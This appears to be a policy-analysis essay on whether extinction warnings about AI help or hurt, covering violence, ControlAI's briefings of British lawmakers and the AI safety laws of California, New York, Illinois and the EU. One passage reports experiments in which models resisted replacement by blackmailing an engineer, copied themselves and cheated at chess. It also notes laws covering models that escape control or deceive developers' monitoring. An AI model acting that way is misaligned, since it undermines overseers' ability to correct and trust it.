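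Platformer pointed out that Altman responded by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", although he and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. If apocalyptic language is dangerous, both campaigners and the heads of AI companies should use less of it.

Present harms can make people violent too. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note that read "No data centers". Police hadn't shared details of a suspect or motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Many of the people who cheered the attack on Altman online came from outside AI safety. Transformer linked their reaction to the sympathy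 many young people had shown for the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive in 2024. A campaign that stirred up anger at billionaires instead of warning about extinction wouldn't necessarily be safer.

No experiment could measure how much doom rhetoric adds to the risk of violence. Coxon's post drew 159 million views. If each view had a one-in-100-million chance of leading to an attack, one or two attacks would be expected, but a study of 10,000 people would almost certainly find none. The best substitute is to compare other movements. Transformer's reporter notes that decades of climate warnings haven't led to the violence one would expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. But the comparison is imperfect, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named executives will kill everyone within a few years.

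That difference suggests what speakers could change. Violence might seem justified to someone who believes that death is nearly certain and close, and that particular people are about to cause it. Saying that the risk is serious and that a law could reduce it gives listeners less reason to attack anybody. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi wrote that a few people worried about AI did need to address their rhetoric, though the great majority did not, and passed on advice to be careful when describing individuals. The Center for AI Safety had already acted on a similar concern when it parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to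 shut the labs down.

PauseAI argues that groups like itself make violence less likely. Frightened people look for something to do, it says, and without a peaceful movement they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. A co-leader of Stop AI told Goldman much the same. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that ignoring people's concerns can fuel resentment and, at the margins, push some towards extremes. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. The suspect in San Francisco had found two peaceful groups online, and both had told him where the limits were. But he never joined a protest or campaign, so we can't tell from his case whether taking part would have restrained him.

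## What persuades lawmakers?

Most experiments on messages about AI have tested the public, but campaigners need lawmakers' votes. Talk of extinction seems to put off fewer lawmakers than political insiders expected. More than 125 British lawmakers have backed a statement that mentions extinction. But the campaign behind the statement didn't try a milder message on a similar group of lawmakers, and it hasn't produced a law.

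### Who a legislator listens to

Unlike a survey respondent, a legislator who supports strict AI regulation may have to vote for a bill, defend it in the local paper and explain herself to party leaders who wanted something else. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of New York University research, US state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and politically engaged partisans influence them most. So a message that slightly worries the average voter may matter less to a legislator than one that angers a few thousand party activists.

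Donors matter too. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused campaign groups in the 2026 midterm elections, with $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter regulation and $27.9 million from groups that oppose it. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That should get politicians' attention, but because the question combined the two subjects, the 56% may include voters who are angry about data centres' electricity use and never think about extinction.

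Unlike a headline, a private briefing also lets a legislator ask basic questions without embarrassment and find out which colleagues already agree. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes testing such briefings in a Southern state legislature. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each person, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those of legislators who hadn't.

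Zelizer's results suggest that legislators learn from briefings and take cues from informed colleagues. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no effect in four experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The messenger may explain the difference, since a caucus speaks for fellow legislators while a lobbyist speaks for a client. If so, campaigners who worry about extinction should care at least as much about who delivers the warning as about how frightening it is.

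### Emails to 7,300 offices

One experiment tested messages about AI on legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only some background on the think tank, and it emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

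One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link for more information, registered for a webinar on AI for legislators, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices in the control group had responded, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories in groups of the same size. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising competition. This was true regardless of party, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Offices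 in states with no AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment shows that an advocate could get a legislator's attention with a story about one man's wrongful arrest. The stories they describe don't involve extinction, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about extinction would have attracted more clicks.

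But a click doesn't mean the legislator will vote for a policy. An aide might click out of curiosity, or because the legislator wants to oppose the think tank's proposal. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can even make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. The emails about AI also went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when such messages were a novelty. Legislators now get far more of them, many from companies.

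### Problems that neither party owns

About a month after the experiment, the same researchers invited the legislators to take a survey. Only 129 offices answered, about 2% of the total, though they came from 44 states. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined the survey answers with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They found broad bipartisan support, even for binding rules.

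Jacobson and colleagues think this was possible because neither party had a settled position on AI. Supporters of these laws relied on academics whom both sides trusted and avoided subjects that already divided the parties. They also used what the researchers call "subsystem shopping", taking a proposal to whichever policy area has the most favourable politics. For example, a rule on algorithms might do better as insurance law than as criminal justice reform. Cooperation became harder as companies coordinated their lobbying, AI became linked to partisan subjects, and legislators moved from studying the technology to restricting it.

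This gives campaigners a reason to talk about extinction that would not show up in experiments on the public. Warnings about jobs can revive old arguments about unions and welfare, and warnings about biased policing can revive arguments about race, but neither party has a traditional position on superintelligence. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that presenting AI as a new problem could avoid triggering automatic partisan reactions.

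The advantage may disappear when campaigners propose a remedy. A conservative who accepts that AI could kill everyone might still object to a federal licensing agency. The laws in the case studies also dealt with particular uses of AI, which are easier to regulate than the most advanced models.

### What local officials expected

Local officials were already worried about AI before campaigners started briefing them on extinction. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and again in 2023, within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%) between 2025 and 2050. Over the same period, 64% worried about weaker data security and 53% saw a threat to American democracy,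 but 62% thought AI would be good for innovation.

Officials could recognise all these dangers from existing technology. An advocate in 2023 could have started with surveillance or misinformation and found most officials already concerned, but those officials would not necessarily have supported strict rules on advanced models.

Local officials don't regulate AI companies the way a national legislature could, and much has happened since 2023, so their answers are most useful as a baseline. Asking officials the same questions now, plus one about losing control of AI, would show whether years of extinction warnings have given them a new worry or only strengthened the old ones.

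### Briefing Parliament about extinction

ControlAI has gone furthest in taking the extinction message directly to lawmakers. In late 2024 its staff began emailing British parliamentarians they had never met, offering to brief them on superintelligence. They had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026, and Alfour cites 112 supporters in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, though both figures are the campaign's own count.

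By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters and had held a little over 160 meetings. Those two numbers make the briefings look more persuasive than they were, because some supporters signed without being in a meeting. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both allies of the campaign, puts the success rate at 48.5% among lawmakers who weren't already supporters when they were briefed. At that rate, the meetings account for about 80 signatures at most, so at least about 45 came in other ways. Persuading nearly half of a group of busy politicians is still impressive.

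In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes how she runs briefings for ControlAI. They last about 45 minutes and are calmer than the word "extinction" might suggest. Most of the politicians she meets know AI mainly as a chatbot that helps with speeches. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituency work, so nobody in the office has time to research AI.

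García Martínez opens by showing a lawmaker the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. Then she explains what worries the signatories. If she began by asserting that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask why, and she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to make that case alone. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and she can use the familiar comparison with aircraft and medicines.

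Lawmakers hear about extinction together with expert opinion, public opinion and the ordinary product-safety argument, and any of these might have persuaded them. ControlAI's figures don't distinguish lawmakers who signed because voters want safety tests from those who signed because they now fear for humanity.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem. She now brings up practical next steps earlier, as research on fear appeals would suggest.

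When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, as Alfour says, and that is the campaign's most valuable result.

The campaign also became easier as it grew. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters introduced her to their colleagues, and MPs were more willing to join people they trusted. She also credits events outside the campaign, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Some lawmakers therefore became interested in the subject because of a harm that was already happening, even though the briefing was about extinction.

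### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes three points:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks if the government keeps its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

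Like the 2023 extinction statement, ControlAI's statement isn't doom rhetoric in the full sense. Its first point reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker can sign it without believing that extinction is likely, or even having an opinion on the question. The second point commits her to believing that superintelligence would be dangerous, but not that anyone will build it soon.

The third point calls for a law, but "binding regulation" could mean anything from compulsory safety reports to a licensing system. The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI wants one and García Martínez says she began arguing for it as lawmakers came to understand the issue. lgonza rates the statement as a high level of commitment, which seems generous because the signatories are asking ministers to do something they had already promised. An MP takes some risk by putting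 her name beside the word "extinction", but much less than by voting against her party.

Many of the supporters also had little say over legislation for the whole country. Of the 125, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the 650 MPs in total.

### The missing comparison

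lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to find out whether 125 supporters in 16 months was a good result. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in a year with the help of well-connected insiders. ControlAI had about three people briefing UK politicians and started with no contacts.

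This is decent evidence that ControlAI is good at recruiting lawmakers, but little evidence about whether extinction was the right subject. The campaigns worked on different issues in different years, and ControlAI had the advantage that AI kept making news. The same three people might have won 60 supporters or 200 with a milder message.

ControlAI could have tested this with a method like Zelizer's. According to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, including those in other countries. It could have randomly chosen half of them to hear about extinction and the other half to hear only about misuse and product safety, then asked everyone to support the same law. With about 140 lawmakers in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 17 percentage points in the share who agreed. It could also have checked a year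 later which group had more often spoken or voted for regulation.

The campaign in lgonza's comparison that most clearly won a law, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, relied instead on pressure from constituents. From 2005, it got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about a climate bill, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. Voters already knew about climate change, which made this easier, but the campaign's success suggests that ControlAI may need more pressure from constituents. ControlAI has started to organise some, and Andrea reports that people used its tools to send British and American lawmakers more than 160,000 messages.

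### From signatures to bills

Besides signing, ControlAI's supporters helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote in May.

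Sobel also introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. It is a private member's bill without the government's backing, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The government has held that existing rules are sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

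In Britain the government largely decides which bills succeed, and AI companies have much better access to it than ControlAI does. Official records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The comparison is a little unfair, as lgonza admits, because ControlAI chose to focus on ordinary members of Parliament. But a campaign that wins over those members can still lose if ministers don't want a law.

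Introducing his bill, Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that a sovereign country could not allow such a threat to its security. The amendment defines an emergency by damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. By July, the campaign had more than 125 lawmakers, and Fortune (2026) described it as an effort to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. The risk of extinction may have got lawmakers interested, but they presented it as a matter of national security when they wanted other politicians to act.

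### Washington before September 2026

Advocates have been warning Congress for longer and have achieved less. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes one advocate's experience of holding 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which existed to persuade Congress directly to pass strong safety laws. He later announced that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found new funding.

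Companies did not have this trouble. García Martínez quotes another advocate's count that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, caused important lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

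The most striking example is Ted Lieu, a California congressman who had said that advanced AI "freaked out" even him. By lgonza's account, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began its British campaign. Yet as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced systems. He may have changed his mind for good reasons rather than because of lobbying. Either way, his signature didn't guarantee his support for a strict law, so ControlAI can't assume that its British signatories will support one.

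Since mid-2025 ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction and the case for a global ban. Most were staff; after about nine months, lgonza counted 18 members. Briefing staff may still be useful, because members often rely on aides to say whether a bill is worth supporting. In the British campaign, by contrast, parliamentarians attended 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings.

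Other advocates have combined warnings of extinction with milder arguments. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers congressional offices a four-page document that includes the 2023 extinction statement, polls, examples of misbehaving AI systems and proposals based on existing national-security powers. When House members met experts in April 2026, the conversation turned to existential fears. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress ignored national security, according to an account posted by Rep. Min's office. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, told the lawmakers, "I don’t think it’s going to kill us," but he still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

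Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that by early 2026 none of this had led Congress to regulate AI in any meaningful way. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a researcher's resignation in September jolted some lawmakers into paying attention, when senators were already working on a bill. Three years of meetings may have prepared Congress to take that warning seriously, or lawmakers may have reacted to the news as anyone else would. ControlAI knows which offices it briefed and when. If the briefings mattered, those offices should have supported safety bills sooner than similar offices it hadn't briefed.

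## Which AI laws passed, and what arguments carried them?

By August 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. The laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the governors who signed the American ones talked about safety, trust and innovation. Extinction was more prominent in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill was also much stricter than the laws that passed, so its veto may not be evidence against talking about extinction.

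| Measure | What it did | Main reasons its backers gave | Part played by extinction talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Made companies report on the largest models and their safety tests | Fraud, bias, jobs, national security | Not in the order, but officials mentioned it |
| EU AI Act (2024), rules on systemic risk | Requires testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Safety, health, fundamental rights | The Commission's president quoted the 2023 statement |
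| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Would have required safety plans, audits and a shutdown capability | Weapons, cyberattacks, lessons from earlier technologies | Prominent in a committee analysis, and opponents used it too |
| US Senate vote (July 2025) | Removed a ten-year block on state AI laws | Children, artists, deepfakes, states' rights | Almost none |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports | Trust, innovation, public safety | Background in a committee analysis |
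| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Similar to SB 53 | Safety, clear rules, consistency with California | Little |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Similar, plus yearly independent audits | Accountability, inaction in Washington | Little |

None of these measures set up a licensing system or halted development. They show which arguments can carry fairly mild laws, but not whether the strictest policies could pass without talk of extinction.

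### Washington and Brussels

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden's stated reasons included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security. But the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model also covered one that could escape human control by deceiving people, a central worry of those who fear extinction.

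Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it isn't also "existential" for an old man when he loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The administration acknowledged the extinction warnings but chose to present them as one concern among many.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. His party had complained in its platform that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so talk of extinction doesn't seem to have been the reason he revoked it. The order's ideas lasted longer in California, where SB 1047 drew on its concepts, as Inside Global Tech noted, and both SB 1047 and SB 53 used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

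The EU's rules are stricter than anything in force in the United States. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. During negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding requirements because they feared the rules would make European AI companies less competitive.

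Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was a more powerful spokesperson for the extinction argument than anyone in the American cases. She quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, three months before negotiators reached a deal. That may have helped, but the statement can't have prompted the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had none, and parliamentary committees voted to add some on 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the statement appeared. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 better explains why they acted when they did.

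### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. No model was that big in June 2024. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or a biological weapon that caused mass deaths. The bill would also have required independent audits, protected whistleblowers and created a new state board. It would have required much more than the annual safety reports that Nate Soares described.

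*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins with an open letter in which AI company employees warned that loss of control could result in human extinction. The staff repeated the phrase when they praised the bill as a strong framework for oversight, and they quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the extinction statement.

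Wiener himself emphasized more familiar dangers. His statement to the committee discussed the benefits of AI and the hard lessons of letting new technologies grow unchecked. He told KQED that people were already trying to do what the bill was meant to prevent, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and said, "It's not science fiction at all." According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called the bill a "commonsense measure" that turned the companies' existing promises into law.

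Opponents mostly argued about cost and practicality. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that developers couldn't foresee every way someone might misuse a model. According to Fortune (2024), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. But some opponents did object to the bill's focus on extinction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained to Wiener that it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and deepfakes.

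The legislature passed the bill anyway. An early version had cleared the state Senate 32 to 1, and the committee whose staff wrote openly about extinction approved it too. So talk of extinction didn't stop most of California's legislators from supporting the bill, even though it gave opponents something to attack.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention extinction. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He had three main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous. It applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. And it imposed "stringent standards" without enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

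Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen other bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests he thought some of the dangers behind SB 1047 were too speculative. But he may not have given his real reasons. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Californian politicians as nervous about upsetting big technology companies, and Newsom may have been nervous too.

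### The bill that he signed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In between, he asked a group of experts led by Li and two others to report on how California should regulate advanced AI. Wiener based much of the new bill on the group's recommendations.

Politicians gave reassuring reasons for SB 53. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote about public safety, cybersecurity, national security and the lack of a federal law. His office's press release was headlined *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and it quoted Wiener praising the law's "commonsense guardrails".

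SB 53 still deals with disasters. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

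People who fear extinction worry about these things, but a legislator didn't have to share that fear to vote for the bill. Fifty people is far below the 5 billion deaths that Shulman and Thornley use to define a global catastrophe.

The two bills differed much more in what they required than in the dangers they addressed:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
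| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53 also became weaker as it went through the legislature. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly committee's analysis, lists what Wiener gave up to satisfy opponents, including audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

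### Why the second bill succeeded

Wiener's own language hardly changed, since he called both bills common sense. The committee's staff opened with extinction in 2024, but in 2025 they mentioned the extinction statement only as background to a passage about loss of control. Still, a committee paper is unlikely to have decided what the governor did. If extinction talk hurt SB 1047, it probably did so by helping critics like Lofgren portray the bill as a response to imaginary dangers. Newsom's demand for evidence fits that explanation, but it would also fit if he simply wanted a milder bill.

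Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor, so the bill had no sponsor tied to the extinction statement. Its supporters still included the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so anyone could easily have connected it with extinction.

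A bigger change was that SB 53 had more supporters and fewer opponents. Parents' groups, children's advocates and the state's labour federation backed it. So did Anthropic, which preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The committee listed 19 organisations as opposing SB 1047 outright in June 2024, but only five for SB 53 in September 2025. The comparison is rough, because the hearings came at different stages and some groups may not have updated their positions. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies still put millions of dollars into a last-minute campaign against SB 53.

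Timing helped supporters in 2025, when they had better evidence of the danger. The committee's staff could describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and others in which models copied themselves or cheated at chess. Several leading companies had already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them was less of a shock. Congress had still not acted, and Newsom would have found it hard to dismiss the recommendations of experts he had chosen himself.

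SB 1047's stricter rules and larger penalties are its most obvious difference from SB 53, and they probably mattered most. But Newsom's stated objections explain only part of his change of mind. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, and both complaints also apply to SB 53. It kept the same threshold for computing power and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it even though the Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out that his own experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. SB 53 did meet his other objection, since it lets developers set their own safety standards, which they must publish and follow.

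Newsom rejected strict rules, then accepted disclosure rules a year later, after a report he had commissioned supported them. These two bills aren't enough to tell how much the report contributed, whether a milder SB 1047 would have passed in 2024, or whether extinction talk was why Newsom didn't sign SB 1047. To test the effect of extinction talk, Wiener would have needed to send Newsom the same bill with a different campaign behind it.

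### New York and Illinois

New York is a slightly better comparison, because the sponsors and the governor stayed the same while the bill changed. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

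Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the text of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators negotiated to restore some stronger measures. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the act on 19 December, a week after Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted.

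Two governors received stricter bills, complained about the burden on developers, and later signed nearly identical disclosure laws. This makes it more likely that the stricter bill's content was the main obstacle in California too, though nobody knows whether Hochul would have vetoed the original New York bill.

New York's final act was still about catastrophe. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* contrasts it with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination and consumer protection. Legislators can therefore pass laws about rare disasters without publicly justifying them by the risk of extinction, at least if the laws are mild.

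Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers similar risks, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), which Wiener had to drop from SB 53. Pritzker said Washington hadn't acted because many politicians there were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). He wanted to stop a few companies from pushing their costs onto ordinary people.

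Pritzker could have given that speech about banks or oil companies. Its argument was enough to pass a law that requires audits, which come close to the second rung of the ladder. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan isn't necessarily testing whether its model is dangerous.

By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) grouped together the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois copied California's bill, so the three laws are not independent successes for moderate language. The bill was much easier to defend once it had survived in the state where most of the leading companies are based.

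### Ninety-nine senators

On 1 July 2025, in the most lopsided vote on AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The vote had almost nothing to do with extinction. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium in the bill, and the Senate's version would have denied federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that enforced AI regulations. Microsoft, Meta and other big technology companies wanted the moratorium, and two White House advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

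The two senators who led the amendment to remove the state AI moratorium gave different reasons, and neither mentioned the end of humanity. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices and children from AI-generated sexual abuse material. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) also defended the right of states to act while Congress did nothing. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Ed Markey, Cantwell's co-sponsor on an earlier amendment, said the vote showed that Congress wouldn't sell out "our kids and local communities" to enrich technology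 billionaires.

Seventeen Republican governors and about 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked lawmakers to remove it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. One was Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, perhaps came closest to doom rhetoric when she wrote that "humans are safe for now", but she put federalism first in the same sentence, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

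The defeat of the federal moratorium is the best example of arguments about near-term harms and local loyalties prevailing over the AI industry. It also helped people who worry about catastrophe, because a moratorium could have made SB 53 and the laws that followed it much harder to enforce.

However, the vote against the moratorium created no new rules for AI companies. Opponents only had to block a proposal, and they could recruit every state that already had an AI law to defend. A senator who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians might still vote against mandatory testing. The margin also overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, since Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

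### Votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Opponents of the centres again won with ordinary complaints, this time about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC for the count, reports that voters sided against data centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

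By then voters had also heard September's extinction warnings, which may have made some more hostile to AI. But residents didn't need to know about superintelligence to vote against a noisy building that might raise their electricity bills.

These votes restrict the buildings where companies train and run AI, but they are not policy on catastrophic risk. A town can stop a company from building on one site, but it doesn't control what the company trains elsewhere. The votes don't require anyone to test a model, report an incident or keep a shutdown switch. A developer could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power supply and using less water, without making its models any safer.

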